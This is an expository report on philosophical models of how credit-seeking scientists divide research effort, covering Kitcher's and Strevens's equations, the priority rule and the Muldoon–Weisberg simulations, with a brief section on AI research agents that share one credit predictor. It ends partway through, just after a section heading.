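# Agent-based models of credit-seeking scientists and the division of cognitive labor

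## The problem of dividing research effort

The division of cognitive labor is how a research community distributes its effort over different problems, or over rival approaches to one problem. Philosophers study it as part of social epistemology, which asks how people can best pursue the truth with the help of others, or despite them. Thomas Kuhn raised the issue in the 1970s, and most of the mathematical work on it, which now includes computer simulations, descends from Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In some of these models, scientists choose what to work on based on what will earn them recognition, and the modeler works out whether their choices spread the community's effort well or concentrate it on a single approach.

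Kitcher illustrates the problem with an invented moment in the history of chemistry. In the early 1770s almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher supposes that just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supported the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's to degree 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the two figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, all of them work on the phlogiston theory that morning and all switch to Lavoisier's once the news has spread. No chemist has made a mistake, but both before and after the switch, nobody is working on a theory that is almost as likely to be right. Kitcher remarks that a philosopher-monarch who directed all research would reject this division of effort.

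A research community can divide its effort badly when every scientist chooses the most promising approach, because one more worker may add more to a less promising one. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes a community searching for a metabolic pathway. One approach is likely to succeed if a reasonable number of people work on it, and another is a long shot but needs only a few. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the favorite has a 50 percent chance of success with ten biochemists and 49 percent with nine, while the long shot has a 5 percent chance with one. If at most one approach can work, moving one person to the long shot raises the community's chance of success from 50 to 54 percent. But the person who moves goes from an approach with a 50 percent chance of success to one with a 5 percent chance. If all ten consider only which approach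 is most likely to lead to the truth, none of them will move.

Kitcher argues that the mismatch in the chemical story can arise even when one theory is well ahead, and that historians have found plenty of scientific decisions that were not clear-cut. A critic who doubts that evidence yields exact numbers can use ranges instead, and the community may still want a minority to work on a theory whose whole range lies below one half. Other critics deny that evidence ranks theories objectively, since reasonable people disagree about which unsolved problems matter most. Kitcher answers them with the case of Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have proved that moving continents would take impossibly large forces, and only a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory. If accepting drift and rejecting it were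 equally reasonable, geology would have done better with a more even split. If the geophysical arguments did make drift implausible, the lopsided split looks about right, but du Toit, who helped to produce it, was choosing irrationally.

Continental drift was eventually accepted, so du Toit's persistence is easy to approve of in hindsight. Kitcher's other example guards against that bias. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston into the 1790s, probably for longer than was reasonable, and the theory never recovered, but Kitcher still thinks it "no bad thing" that somebody gave it every chance. Neither case shows how much the holdouts' work was worth or how many holdouts there should have been.

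### Believing a theory and working on it

The problem seems easy to solve, because scientists can work on a theory without believing it, as the philosopher Larry Laudan had pointed out in the 1970s. Every chemist could believe the better-supported theory while some of them worked on the other, and the community should care about the distribution of work rather than of belief.

Kitcher accepts the distinction but denies that it solves the puzzle, because it doesn't explain why any particular chemist should work on a theory she thinks is probably false. If she believes the better-supported theory because she wants true beliefs, the same aim gives her a reason to work on that theory, since developing one that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs. Working on the weaker theory begins to look rational for her only when she is considered as a member of a group.

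Even a lone scientist has some reason to leave the leading hypothesis now and then and test an unfamiliar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) gives the example of a researcher seeking a better treatment for a disease, who can either exploit the dominant idea about its cause or explore new ones. But such reasons do not by themselves produce a sensible division of labor, because scientists who have the same evidence and reason from it in the same way will all explore, and then return to the leading hypothesis, at the same times.

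Kitcher describes a conflict between two aims. A scientist may want to hold as many true beliefs as possible herself, and she may also want the whole scientific community, including its future members, to end up with as many as possible. The *community optimum* is the allocation of scientists that gives the community its best chance of success. Individual and collective rationality conflict whenever scientists who each pick the option they rank highest arrive at a worse allocation. Defining a rational scientist as one who chooses whatever serves the group would remove the conflict, but Kitcher sees this as a new, altruistic ideal, rather different from what philosophers have usually meant by rationality. The redefinition would not help much in practice either, because real scientists are imperfect altruists and no central authority assigns them to their posts.

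### Credit and the priority rule

Scientists also want *credit*, which in this literature means recognition by other scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* also includes the promotions, grants and other benefits that follow from that recognition. The sociologist Robert Merton was one of the first to take this motive seriously. Kitcher's innovation was to treat credit as something scientists try to maximize, as an economist would, and to calculate how they would then behave.

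Under the *priority rule*, the first person to make a discovery gets all or nearly all the credit for it, and others working toward the same goal get next to nothing, however close they came. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) treats this rule, and any other scheme of scientific rewards, as a way to allocate resources among research programs.

Rewards might affect how scientists divide their effort among approaches. A scientist who wants credit must consider both whether an approach will succeed and whether she will be the first to succeed with it. Her chance of being first depends heavily on how many people are already working on the approach, a number that doesn't matter to a scientist who simply backs the theory with the most evidence. Kitcher therefore asked whether people with baser motives might do more for their community's knowledge than high-minded inquirers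 would. But Merton and many after him have argued that the hunger for priority drives scientific fraud, so a reward scheme could distribute scientists well among approaches and still corrupt what they report.

### Approaches and problems

In Kitcher's model, a scientist chooses between *approaches*, which are rival ways of attacking one *problem*. An approach can be a theory, a research program or a method, and Kitcher works out his main case for two methods of finding the structure of a single molecule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same model as a choice between two problems, one more promising than the other.

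The distinction between approaches and problems matters. When two teams take different approaches to the same problem, one team's success makes the other's unnecessary, and under the priority rule the slower team gets no credit. When they work on different problems, both can produce worthwhile results without taking credit from each other. Spreading scientists over approaches hedges against having picked the wrong one, while spreading them over problems means deciding which questions deserve an answer, which requires some judgment of how much each answer is worth.

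Kitcher discusses the allocation of scientists across whole fields only at the end of his article, where he notes that the difficulty of retraining may hinder it. He also raises the larger question of how much a society should spend on science, given everything else it wants. The line between approach and problem is less sharp in some later work. Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon simulated scientists searching a landscape of possible research, in which an approach includes the research question as well as the instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. A simulated scientist who moves to a neighboring approach may therefore be asking a slightly different question on the same general topic.

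### Equations and simulations

Kitcher and Strevens write down equations and solve them. They first specify the reward and how each approach's chance of success depends on the number of people working on it. They can then calculate, for any allocation of scientists to approaches, whether a scientist would gain by switching. They look for an *equilibrium*, an allocation in which nobody would gain by switching. If the reward is credit, this is a *credit equilibrium*.

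Kitcher took the idea partly from evolutionary biology, particularly R. A. Fisher's explanation of why males and females are usually about equally common. When one sex is scarce, parents who produce more of it tend to have more grandchildren, which corrects the scarcity. Kitcher checks both whether a community would stay at a given allocation, which makes it an equilibrium, and whether the community can reach it from where it starts. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone's knowledge, so the modeler also calculates the community optimum from the same assumptions about success and looks at how far apart the two allocations are.

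Weisberg points out that this method works best with a fixed list of projects, and that it requires every scientist to know each project's chances of success and what everyone else is doing. Kitcher defends the assumption that scientists know these things as a familiar idealization. He argues that philosophers who study evidence routinely assign exact probabilities to theories, although scientists make only rough judgments, and that scientists do have a rough sense of when too many people are using a method or when a method is hopeless without a critical mass. This defense is fair for a small field whose members all know one another, but it is weaker for an approach that nobody has tried, because there is no record from which to judge its chances even roughly.

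Simulations let the modeler drop much of this knowledge. An *agent-based model* is a computer program that simulates many simple agents, each following fixed rules, to show how the group behaves. Social scientists used such programs in the 1970s and 1980s to study segregation and cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sociologist Nigel Gilbert was the first to apply the method to science, in 1997, when he tried to reproduce known statistical regularities such as the growth in the number of publications. Philosophers followed about a decade later with more abstract programs, including Weisberg and Muldoon's landscapes and Kevin Zollman's simulations of scientists who share their results.

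To build an agent-based model, a modeler typically gives each agent a starting position or belief and a rule for choosing its next action based on what it has found and what it can observe of its neighbors. The agents can differ from one another and can know almost nothing beyond their own surroundings. They act over many rounds, and the modeler then measures something about the group, such as whether it has settled on the better of two hypotheses. Because chance affects the starting points and often the results of the simulated experiments, a single run is weak evidence. Zollman ran his simulation 10,000 times for each condition.

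Modelers who use landscape simulations give up a clear benchmark because, as Weisberg notes, the community optimum is not easy to calculate. They have to try different mixtures of agents and compare the results. The agents in these two early families of simulation receive no credit. They look for significant or true results, so the simulations bear on rules of search and on communication, and only indirectly on rewards.

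Both methods leave out nearly everything about real laboratories. Šešelja, in *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, classes most simulations of science as theoretical abstractions rather than models of a particular case or class of cases, and considers their function primarily exploratory. Such abstract models can at least show that an outcome is possible. If agents following a few rules get stuck on the worse hypothesis, those rules are enough to produce that result in that setting, without any stupidity or fraud.

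A modeler can also test which assumptions produce an outcome. They change the numerical settings, then the assumptions themselves, and then perhaps rebuild the model in a different framework, and check whether the outcome still occurs. An outcome that occurs only in small communities, or only when the evidence is hard to interpret, may still be informative about those conditions.

Several philosophers have argued that a simulation has to be tested against data before anyone uses it to explain an episode in the history of science or to advise on policy. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman reply that a model can be useful without such tests, much as a thought experiment can, when its purpose is to illustrate what could happen. The two positions are mostly compatible, since the need for data depends on how the model is used. For example, advising a funding agency on how to distribute its grants requires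 more than showing what could happen.

### Research agents and a shared judge of credit

Software now does some research, so the problem of dividing effort applies to it too. A *language model* is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can write text, including computer code and research plans. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by letting it try things, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. An *AI research agent* is a language model that proposes and carries out research over many steps, using tools such as a search engine and a computer for running programs.

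Such an agent needs a way to choose what to work on. Its developers can supply a *credit predictor*, a model trained to estimate which research will earn recognition, such as citations. The agent can consult the predictor when it compares ideas, or the developers can use the predictor's estimates as rewards in reinforcement learning.

To keep his algebra manageable, Kitcher assumed that all scientists rate rival theories by the same standard. This is a drastic simplification for human chemists, as Priestley's stubbornness shows, but it is almost literally true of a large number of agents that all consult one credit predictor. If the predictor overrates an approach, the agents that rely on the predictor are liable to overrate that approach together, which is a *correlated error*. The question is whether expected credit, estimated by one model for all the agents, would spread them over rival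 approaches or send them all to the same one, and how much this depends on whether the estimate accounts for the number of agents already working on each approach.

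## Kitcher's and Strevens's models of credit and the choice of approach

Kitcher works out his model for a "very important molecule," or VIM, whose structure many chemists want to know. They can take X-ray photographs to rule out bonding patterns, or they can guess at the structure and build tinker-toy models. Everyone agrees that an individual chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use that method. But only model-building could have revealed the structure, and the chemists "are still working on the problem." Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) note in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that the real case behind the story is DNA.

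In a neighboring country, the chemists are ruthless egoists who work on VIM because whoever discovers its structure will win a coveted prize. Kitcher compares each country's division of effort with the best possible one.

### Return functions and the community optimum

A *return function*, written p(n), is the probability that an approach succeeds when n people work on it. Kitcher assumes that it is zero when nobody works on the approach, rises with every extra worker, and levels off at the approach's chance of success with unlimited effort. If that ceiling is 0.6, the approach has a 40 percent chance of failing however many people join it. Kitcher credits Stephen Stich with the point that more workers don't always help, because too many people observing sensitive organisms in the field may disturb the behavior they came to study.

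Kitcher also assumes that chemists can recognize a correct answer and that the two approaches cannot both succeed. He admits that the second assumption is not trivial, but says that he makes it only to shorten the algebra and that the conclusions are similar without it. Given the second assumption, the community's chance of success is the sum p₁(n₁) + p₂(n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people on each approach.

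His simpler family of return functions has the form

p(n) = c(1 − e^(−kn)),

where c is the ceiling and k measures how quickly the approach responds to extra workers. The first worker adds the most. With k = 0.3, for example, each later worker adds about 74 percent as much as the one before.

To find the community optimum, imagine the philosopher-monarch moving one worker from the first approach to the second. The first approach's chance of success falls by roughly its slope, p₁'(n₁), which economists call the *marginal return*. The second approach's chance rises by roughly p₂'(n₂). The move helps the community as long as the second number is larger, so the monarch should keep moving people until

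p₁'(n₁) = p₂'(n₂).

If the slopes fall steadily as people join, no other division does better, unless even the last worker on the favorite adds more than the first worker would add on the alternative. In that case, the monarch should leave everyone where they are.

For Kitcher's simpler functions, with the same k for both approaches and N scientists in all, the equation has the solution

n₁ = N/2 + (ln c₁ − ln c₂)/2k.

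The monarch starts from an even split and shifts some workers toward the approach with the higher ceiling. The size of this shift depends on the ratio of the two ceilings and on k, but not on the size of the community. Some division is best whenever ln c₁ − ln c₂ is less than kN. A community should therefore divide its effort if it has many workers, if the chance of success rises quickly as workers join an approach, or if the two approaches have similar ceilings.

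### Chemists who want the truth and chemists who want the prize

Kitcher considers several rules for a chemist who cares only about the truth. One is to pick the approach with the higher maximum chance of success. Another is to ignore her colleagues and pick the approach that gives a single worker the better chance. If one approach is ahead on both counts, every such chemist picks it under either rule.

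Alternatively, she might count the colleagues already on each approach, r on the first and s on the second, and join the first when p₁(r + 1) is greater than p₂(s + 1). She then works on whichever approach is more likely to succeed once she has joined it. This doesn't solve the problem either, because each new recruit makes an approach more likely to succeed and so more attractive to the next chemist who follows the rule.

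The egoists also consider how many colleagues are working on an approach, but they see them as competitors. Kitcher assumes that if an approach succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning the prize. A chemist's expected credit is therefore p(n)/n, the *average return* on her approach. Kitcher compares this to a lottery that may not pay out. Each new worker buys a ticket, which makes a payout somewhat more likely but lowers every other ticket's chance of winning if there is one. The resulting fall in each worker's expected credit is called *crowding*.

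A chemist on the first approach gains by switching if p₂(n₂ + 1)/(n₂ + 1) is greater than p₁(n₁)/n₁. The "+ 1" is there because she has to count herself among the people on the approach she joins. When nobody on either side can gain by switching, the community has reached a credit equilibrium. Apart from the rounding that comes from having whole people, this happens when

p₁(n₁)/n₁ = p₂(n₂)/n₂.

The monarch therefore equalizes marginal returns, while the egoists equalize average returns. To see the difference, suppose that n people work on an approach and one more joins them. Her expected credit is p(n + 1)/(n + 1), but she adds only p(n + 1) − p(n) to the chance that the approach succeeds. The rest of her expected credit comes from her n colleagues, whose own chances at the prize each fall slightly. The community cares only about what she adds, since it gains nothing from having one chemist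 win the prize instead of another, but she has no reason to distinguish what she adds from what she takes from her colleagues. Fishing boats crowd onto the richer of two grounds for the same reason, since each skipper counts fish that another boat would have caught anyway.

With Kitcher's simpler functions and equal values of k, the favorite always attracts too many egoists. At the community optimum both approaches have the same marginal return, but the favorite has more workers, and the gap between average and marginal return grows with the number of workers. The average return is therefore higher on the favorite, so chemists switch to it.

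### An example with ten scientists

An example invented for this report illustrates the size of the effect. Ten scientists choose between a favorite with return function 0.6(1 − e^(−0.3n)) and a long shot with return function 0.3(1 − e^(−0.3n)). At most one of the approaches can succeed.

| Scientists on the favorite and the long shot | Community's chance of success | Expected credit for each person on the favorite | Expected credit for each person on the long shot |
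|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.570 | 0.057 | none there |
| 9 and 1 | 0.637 | 0.062 | 0.078 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.681 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.705 | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.710 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.699 | 0.093 | 0.047 |

If all ten choose the better approach, the community has a 57 percent chance of success. If they start there but want the prize, the first person to switch to the long shot raises her expected credit from 0.057 to 0.078. A second person who switches raises hers from 0.062 to 0.068.

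The movement then stops, because nobody gains by switching. If one of the eight scientists on the favorite left, she would become the third person on the long shot and her expected credit would fall from 0.068 to 0.059. If one of the two on the long shot went back, she would become the ninth person on the favorite and her expected credit would fall from 0.068 to 0.062. Eight and two is therefore the credit equilibrium. It is the only one, because in every other split somebody gains by moving toward it.

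The desire for credit raises the community's chance of success from 0.570 to 0.681. The best split, six and four, gives 0.710, so the egoists get about four-fifths of the improvement that a monarch could have achieved. (The formula for the optimum puts 6.16 scientists on the favorite. A community that could divide a person's time that finely would reach 0.711.)

The rest of the improvement is lost because the eighth person on the favorite has no incentive to switch to the long shot. She has a 6.8 percent chance at the prize, but she adds only 1.9 percentage points to the favorite's chance of success. The other 4.9 points come out of her seven colleagues' chances at the prize. If she switched, she would add 4.3 points to the long shot's chance of success, and the community would gain 2.4 points overall, but she would lose 0.9 points of expected credit.

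Credit-seekers are also slow to start dividing their labor. With these return functions, a community of four should already send one person to the long shot, but egoists would all stay with the favorite until there were at least seven of them. The loss shrinks in larger communities. Twenty egoists would split 14 and 6 and have a 0.841 chance of success, against 0.858 for the best split of 11 and 9. Forty egoists would still put too many people on the favorite, 27 instead of 21, but this would lower their chance of success only from 0.898 to 0.894, because both approaches would already have nearly all the workers they can use.

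Kitcher proves more generally that when k is large, there is a credit equilibrium near n₁ = c₁N/(c₁ + c₂), which the community can reach from any starting point. If the favorite is only slightly better than its rival, the community's chance of success at that equilibrium is close to the optimum. The formula for n₁ is unreliable for small communities whose approaches respond slowly. In the ten-scientist example, it predicts 6.7 people on the favorite instead of eight, which would make the egoists look much closer to the optimum than they are.

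The two kinds of scientist in the example also respond differently when many people choose the same approach. Suppose that all ten had started on the long shot. A truth-seeker who considers how many colleagues are on each approach would stay, because ten people on the long shot have a 28.5 percent chance of success, while she alone would have a 15.6 percent chance on the favorite. A credit-seeker would switch to the favorite, because her own share of the long shot's chance is under 3 percent.

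### Approaches that need a critical mass

So far the first worker on an approach has been the most useful one. Kitcher suspects that this is often unrealistic and that an approach may make little progress until enough people work on it. His second family of return functions is S-shaped:

p(n) = c(3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³) for n below m, and p(n) = c from then on.

m is the number of workers at which the approach reaches its ceiling. Kitcher writes it as kN, a fixed fraction of the community. If m is less than half the community, the monarch can and should bring both approaches up to their ceilings. If m is between half the community and all of it, only one approach can reach its ceiling, but it's still better to divide the workers and leave the favorite a little short of its ceiling, because near the top of the S an extra worker adds almost nothing to the favorite and would add more to the other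 approach. Once m is as large as the whole community, everyone should work on the favorite.

With these functions, the community may never reach a good equilibrium even though one exists. Suppose there are 100 scientists, with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 and m = 20 (again invented numbers). Any split that leaves at least 20 people on each approach gives a 0.9 chance of success, and the credit equilibrium of 67 and 33 is one of those splits. But if all 100 begin on the favorite, each has a 0.6 percent chance at the prize. Somebody who left alone would have a chance of about 0.2 percent, because one person can do so little on the other approach. So the egoists all stay on the favorite, as the truth-seekers do, and the community's chance of success remains at 0.6.

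Kitcher's remedy is for several people to leave together. If four scientists in the example moved at once, each would have about a 0.8 percent chance, which is higher than the chance they gave up. A fifth would do better still by joining them, and more would follow until the community was split 67 to 33. Kitcher imagines laboratories whose directors can take their graduate students along, and concludes that some "local autocracy" can make a community more flexible.

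Kitcher warns that a community may be too big for self-interest to divide it well. This is true in his formula only because he makes the critical mass a fixed fraction of the community, so a larger community needs more people to get an approach going. If the critical mass stayed at 20, growth would instead encourage scientists to divide, because each one's share of the credit from the favored approach would shrink. Once the community reached 276 scientists, one of them could do better by switching to another approach alone. As Kitcher says in a parenthesis, a large critical mass is what keeps self-interested scientists on the same approach.

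### From methods to theories

The VIM case involves a choice between methods. The choice between theories is harder to model because a theory may fail to overcome its current problems, and it may be false. Kitcher simplifies by assuming that exactly one of two rival theories is true, the first with probability q₁ and the second with probability q₂, and that any theory that overcomes all its problems is true.

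If everyone works on the first theory, the community gains a value u₁ if the theory is true and loses u₁ if it is false, so it can expect (q₁ − q₂)u₁. If it puts enough people on both theories, it gains a smaller value u₂ when the true one overcomes its problems, which happens with probability p, and otherwise gains nothing. Dividing the community is therefore better when

p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

With the probabilities in Kitcher's phlogiston story, 0.51 and 0.49, the right-hand side is only 2 percent of u₁, so almost any chance of settling the dispute justifies a split. The result depends heavily on how bad it is for everyone to work on a false theory. If that merely wasted their time and had a value of zero, the right-hand side would be 51 percent of u₁, and the community would need a much better chance of settling the dispute to justify a split.

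Scientists choosing between two theories may want to be remembered as early supporters of the one that won. If both theories already have enough supporters, this desire leads to an equilibrium in which each theory's share of the scientists equals its probability of being true. With Kitcher's phlogiston figures, 51 of every 100 chemists would work on phlogiston and 49 on Lavoisier's chemistry.

Motives other than credit could also keep a minority at work on a weaker theory. Kitcher mentions perseverance, personal investment, national loyalty and devotion to political causes. Any of these might keep someone on an approach that so few people are pursuing that credit alone would not attract them.

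### Strevens's explanation of the priority rule

Kitcher's prize is a convenient device, and he doesn't explain why science should reward people in one way rather than another. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens addresses that question for the priority rule, which scientists actually follow. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, quote his definition of the rule, under which the community rewards actual achievement, not effort or talent, and counts only the first discovery as an achievement.

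Strevens argues that the priority rule distributes scientists well among projects, though it may look harmful because the runner-up may have been as able and diligent as the winner. In his account, as Rubin and Schneider describe it, individual scientists decide what to work on, but the scientific community as a whole hands out prestige and so can make a project more or less rewarding.

Strevens compares the priority rule with other reward schemes. Under the scheme he calls Marge, a scientist's reward depends on her marginal contribution to her project's chance of success. Muldoon and Weisberg explain that she calculates her expected reward by multiplying that contribution by the total reward. If the values of different projects' successes add up, she makes the same comparison as the philosopher-monarch. In the ten-scientist example, Marge would keep six people on the favorite and four on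 the long shot, which is the community's optimum. Nobody would want to switch, because the sixth person on the favorite adds 3.5 percentage points to its chance of success and would add 2.3 to the long shot's, while the fourth person on the long shot adds 3.2 points there and would add 2.6 on the favorite.

Marge would be difficult to run because someone would have to estimate the project's chance of success without each scientist. It would also leave much of the credit unawarded. When the ten scientists are split six and four, their expected rewards total about a third of a prize, although there is a 71 percent chance that someone makes the discovery.

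Muldoon and Weisberg simulated Marge with two projects that differed only in difficulty, the harder one needing more workers to reach the same maximum chance of success. When there were few scientists, all of them chose the easier project. As the community grew, a minority moved to the harder one, which eventually had more people than the easier one. A monarch would divide the scientists the same way, because the easier project nears its maximum chance of success with fewer workers, and additional scientists then help the harder one more. Strevens's equations lead to the same pattern.

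Strevens's other scheme is the priority rule, which he argues produces a nearly optimal distribution. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* argues that the rule is especially well suited to cases where a second success adds little benefit to society, which Strevens considers characteristic of science. A second field of wheat feeds as many people as the first, but a second discovery of the structure of DNA adds much less, although it may provide some reassurance that the first was correct.

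Suppose now that both approaches can succeed, and that they succeed or fail independently. If every success is equally valuable, the ten scientists should still divide six and four. If a second success is worthless, they should divide seven and three, which gives a 0.611 chance of at least one success. A success on the long shot is then more likely to be redundant than a success on the favorite, because the favorite has a good chance of succeeding anyway and the long shot rarely succeeds.

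The priority rule changes a scientist's incentives in the same direction. If both approaches would succeed, the slower one earns nothing, and this risk weighs more on the long shot because its rival is stronger. The calculation below is an illustration and not Strevens's own proof. Suppose that scientists receive their marginal contribution to their approach's chance of winning, and that when both approaches would succeed, each is equally likely to be first. The three conditions are then:

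- if the community pays for every success, p₁' = p₂';
- under priority, p₁'(1 − p₂/2) = p₂'(1 − p₁/2);
- at the community optimum, when a second success is worthless, p₁'(1 − p₂) = p₂'(1 − p₁).

If scientists can divide their time, the corresponding numbers on the favorite are about 6.2, 6.5 and 7.1. Priority moves the community toward the optimum, but only about a third of the way here. The effect would be larger if the favorite were likely to finish first as well as more likely to succeed.

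The result depends on how the people on the winning approach share the reward. If they have equal chances at the prize, as in Kitcher's model, the favorite is already overcrowded, and priority makes the crowding worse. In the same example with independent successes, all ten scientists would stay on the favorite, where each has a 5.7 percent chance at the prize. A scientist who switched alone would have a 7.8 percent chance of succeeding, but only a 5.6 percent chance at the prize, because someone on the favorite might succeed first. So priority gives good results only if scientists' rewards reflect what they add, which might not be the case in a pure race between individuals.

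### How the two explanations differ

Kitcher shows that selfish motives can sometimes help a community. Strevens explains a particular institution, the priority rule, and argues that his account fits its distinctive features better than earlier explanations do. Kitcher ends his article by saying that it would be highly surprising if science's existing social structures turned out to be optimal, since people with quite different aims created them. Strevens, by contrast, defends one of the most prominent of those structures.

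Strevens also claims that the priority rule is fair. Rubin and Schneider report that he treats it as a special case of society's "grand reward scheme," under which people receive rewards in proportion to the benefit they provide. On this view, the runner-up has no complaint when she goes unrewarded, because society already had the discovery. The scheme does not take effort or luck into account.

Kitcher also allows for S-shaped returns, while Strevens requires each extra worker to add less than the one before and otherwise leaves the function open. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) attributes this decline to scientists answering the easier and more interesting questions first, which leaves later contributors less that is worth doing. It also contrasts Kitcher's equal shares with Strevens's rule that most of the reward goes to whoever comes first. But Strevens's requirement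 of diminishing returns excludes the cases in which Kitcher found egoists stuck on the favored approach, and that makes a good division of labor easier to reach.

### What both models assume

As Weisberg pointed out, both models assume that the list of approaches is fixed and that scientists know each approach's return function and how many people are already working on it.

Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's objection that real scientists disagree about how promising an approach is. Their disagreement might spread them over several approaches even if they cared only about the truth. Viola adds that, worse, they might all agree on a wrong estimate. The egoists would then still respond to crowding, but they would be dividing a wrong estimate by the number of workers.

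Knowing how many scientists are working on each approach is just as important. In the ten-scientist example, a scientist who leaves the favorite for the long shot gains if one person is already working on it but loses if two are, so she needs to know the number before deciding. When Muldoon and Weisberg simulated scientists who lack this knowledge, the resulting divisions of labor were much worse.

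The order of decisions matters too. Both models describe what one scientist would do once everyone else has chosen. If all ten scientists on the favorite decided at the same moment, based on the same headcount, each would see that the empty long shot offered 0.078 instead of 0.057, and all ten would move. At the next opportunity they would all move back. Muldoon and Weisberg avoid this in their simulations by letting the scientists choose one at a time, in random order, and repeating the process ten times.

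Finally, the models assume that scientists lose nothing by switching methods. Viola objects that a scientist always loses something when she switches, and concludes that the training and hiring of new scientists matter a great deal for the division of labor. Even a fairly small loss would change the outcome of the example. The second person to leave the favorite gains only about half a percentage point of expected credit. If retraining set her back by more than that, only one of the ten scientists would leave the favorite, and the community's chance of success would be 0.637 instead of 0.681. If the loss were more than about two percentage points, all ten would stay on the favorite.

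## Later mathematical models in which credit divides effort badly

Kitcher and Strevens assumed that scientists have accurate information and that the community always credits the right person. Later modelers relaxed these assumptions, mostly one at a time, and found that credit often divides effort worse than it does in the earlier models. How much worse depends on which assumption is relaxed, and several of these objections to the earlier models have good replies.

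### Scientists who see only part of their field

Muldoon and Weisberg scattered 500 simulated scientists over a square 35 units wide whose opposite edges were joined, so nobody was at an edge. Distance represented how hard it was for two scientists to communicate. Each scientist could see what colleagues within a certain radius were working on, and ignored everyone else. As in their full-information simulation of Strevens's Marge scheme, the scientists chose between an easier and a harder project that were otherwise alike.

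With a radius of about 24 units, everyone could see everyone and the scientists divided well between the two projects. As the radius shrank, more of them chose the easier project. At 12 units a majority did, a severe misallocation for a community of that size, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. Yet the scientists could still see many of their colleagues. A radius of 12 units covers 37 percent of the square, so each scientist knew what roughly 185 others were doing, and at 7 units each could see about 60.

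The same mistake can occur in the ten-scientist example, where, under Marge, six people stay on the favorite and four on the long shot. Suppose one of the four can see only one colleague on each approach. She thinks she would be the second person on either, which would add 11.5 percentage points on the favorite and 5.8 on the long shot, so she switches to the favorite.

Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the colleagues a scientist sees would be a biased sample of the field, because people in the same laboratory tend to work on similar problems. She also needs the actual number of people on each project. To estimate that from a sample, she would have to know the size of the field, and membership lists and conference attendance are weak guides to it. But even a poor guess is better than ignoring everyone out of sight, as the simulated scientists do, and they probably wouldn't abandon the harder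 project completely if they made one. The bias in the sample might even help, because a scientist surrounded by people on her own approach would overestimate how crowded it is and so have a reason to leave.

Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that scientists agree on the return functions. They argue that a project's underlying chance of success must be either zero, as for phlogiston chemists seeking the principles of chemical reactivity, or one, as for the proponents of DNA as the molecule of heredity. On their view, a figure such as 0.25 can only describe how much scientists are willing to bet, and different scientists will bet differently. This argument does not fit Kitcher's case of the very important molecule, because people using a sound method can still run out of time or luck. However, scientists could disagree about an objective chance too, so the doubt about whether they agree on the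 return functions remains.

To measure the effect of such disagreement, Muldoon and Weisberg gave each of the 500 scientists a personal estimate of how easy each project was. The estimates followed a bell curve centered on the true values, 0.02 for the harder project and 0.03 for the easier one. With a standard deviation of 0.005, 1 percent of the scientists ended up on the wrong project. This share rose to 2.5 percent with a standard deviation of 0.01 and 7 percent with 0.02. The disagreement in the last case is extreme, since about one scientist in six gets a negative estimate for the harder project. When the easier project's true value was 0.06, the share on the wrong project rose to between 2 and 12 percent.

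With 500 scientists, the excess always went to the easier project. With only 50, it went to the harder project, which about 17 percent wrongly chose even at the smallest standard deviation. This is presumably because nearly everyone in a small community should work on the easier project, so most mistakes are choices of the harder one.

Muldoon and Weisberg then combined restricted vision with disagreement about the odds. At vision radii between 24 and 9 units, the division was worse than with either problem alone, but between 9 and 5 units it improved. Scientists who could see few colleagues overvalued the easier project, but some also happened to overrate the harder one, which partly cancelled the first error. Overall, not knowing what colleagues were doing worsened the division in these simulations far more than disagreement about the odds did.

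The simulations also weaken Strevens's case for the priority rule. He favored the rule because it moves scientists toward the project most likely to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg found that poorly informed scientists already crowd onto that project. They therefore expect the priority rule to make the crowding worse and perhaps leave nobody on the alternative, but they give no figures for poorly informed scientists working under that rule.

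### Herding

In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) examines how his earlier, favorable account of the priority rule might fail. He considers several causes of herding, which he defines as one research program having far more researchers than is optimal. A program that deserves its popularity is therefore not a case of herding.

*Herding and the quest for credit* describes a case in which a program labeled "predictive" attracts a greater share of scientists than its intrinsic merits warrant. According to the paper, a "braking effect" may reduce this bias but cannot undo it.

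Crowding can act as such a brake in Kitcher's model. Suppose everyone in the ten-scientist example believes that the favorite's ceiling is 0.7, when it is really 0.6. Nine people then work on the favorite instead of eight, and the community's chance of success falls from 0.681 to 0.637. If they believe that the ceiling is 0.9, all ten work on it. In a community of forty, a believed ceiling of 0.9 puts 31 people on the favorite instead of 27, and the chance of success falls only from 0.894 to 0.880. The brake works much better in the larger community because each person's share of the favorite is so small that even an inflated estimate does not attract everyone.

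Strevens compares real science with a community run by an imaginary Superintendent who assigns all researchers to programs. Funding agencies such as the US National Science Foundation sponsor work in areas they consider neglected, but he describes their power over the division of labor as minuscule compared with the Superintendent's. The agencies could correct a small bias more easily than a large one.

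### Joining the race for a big problem

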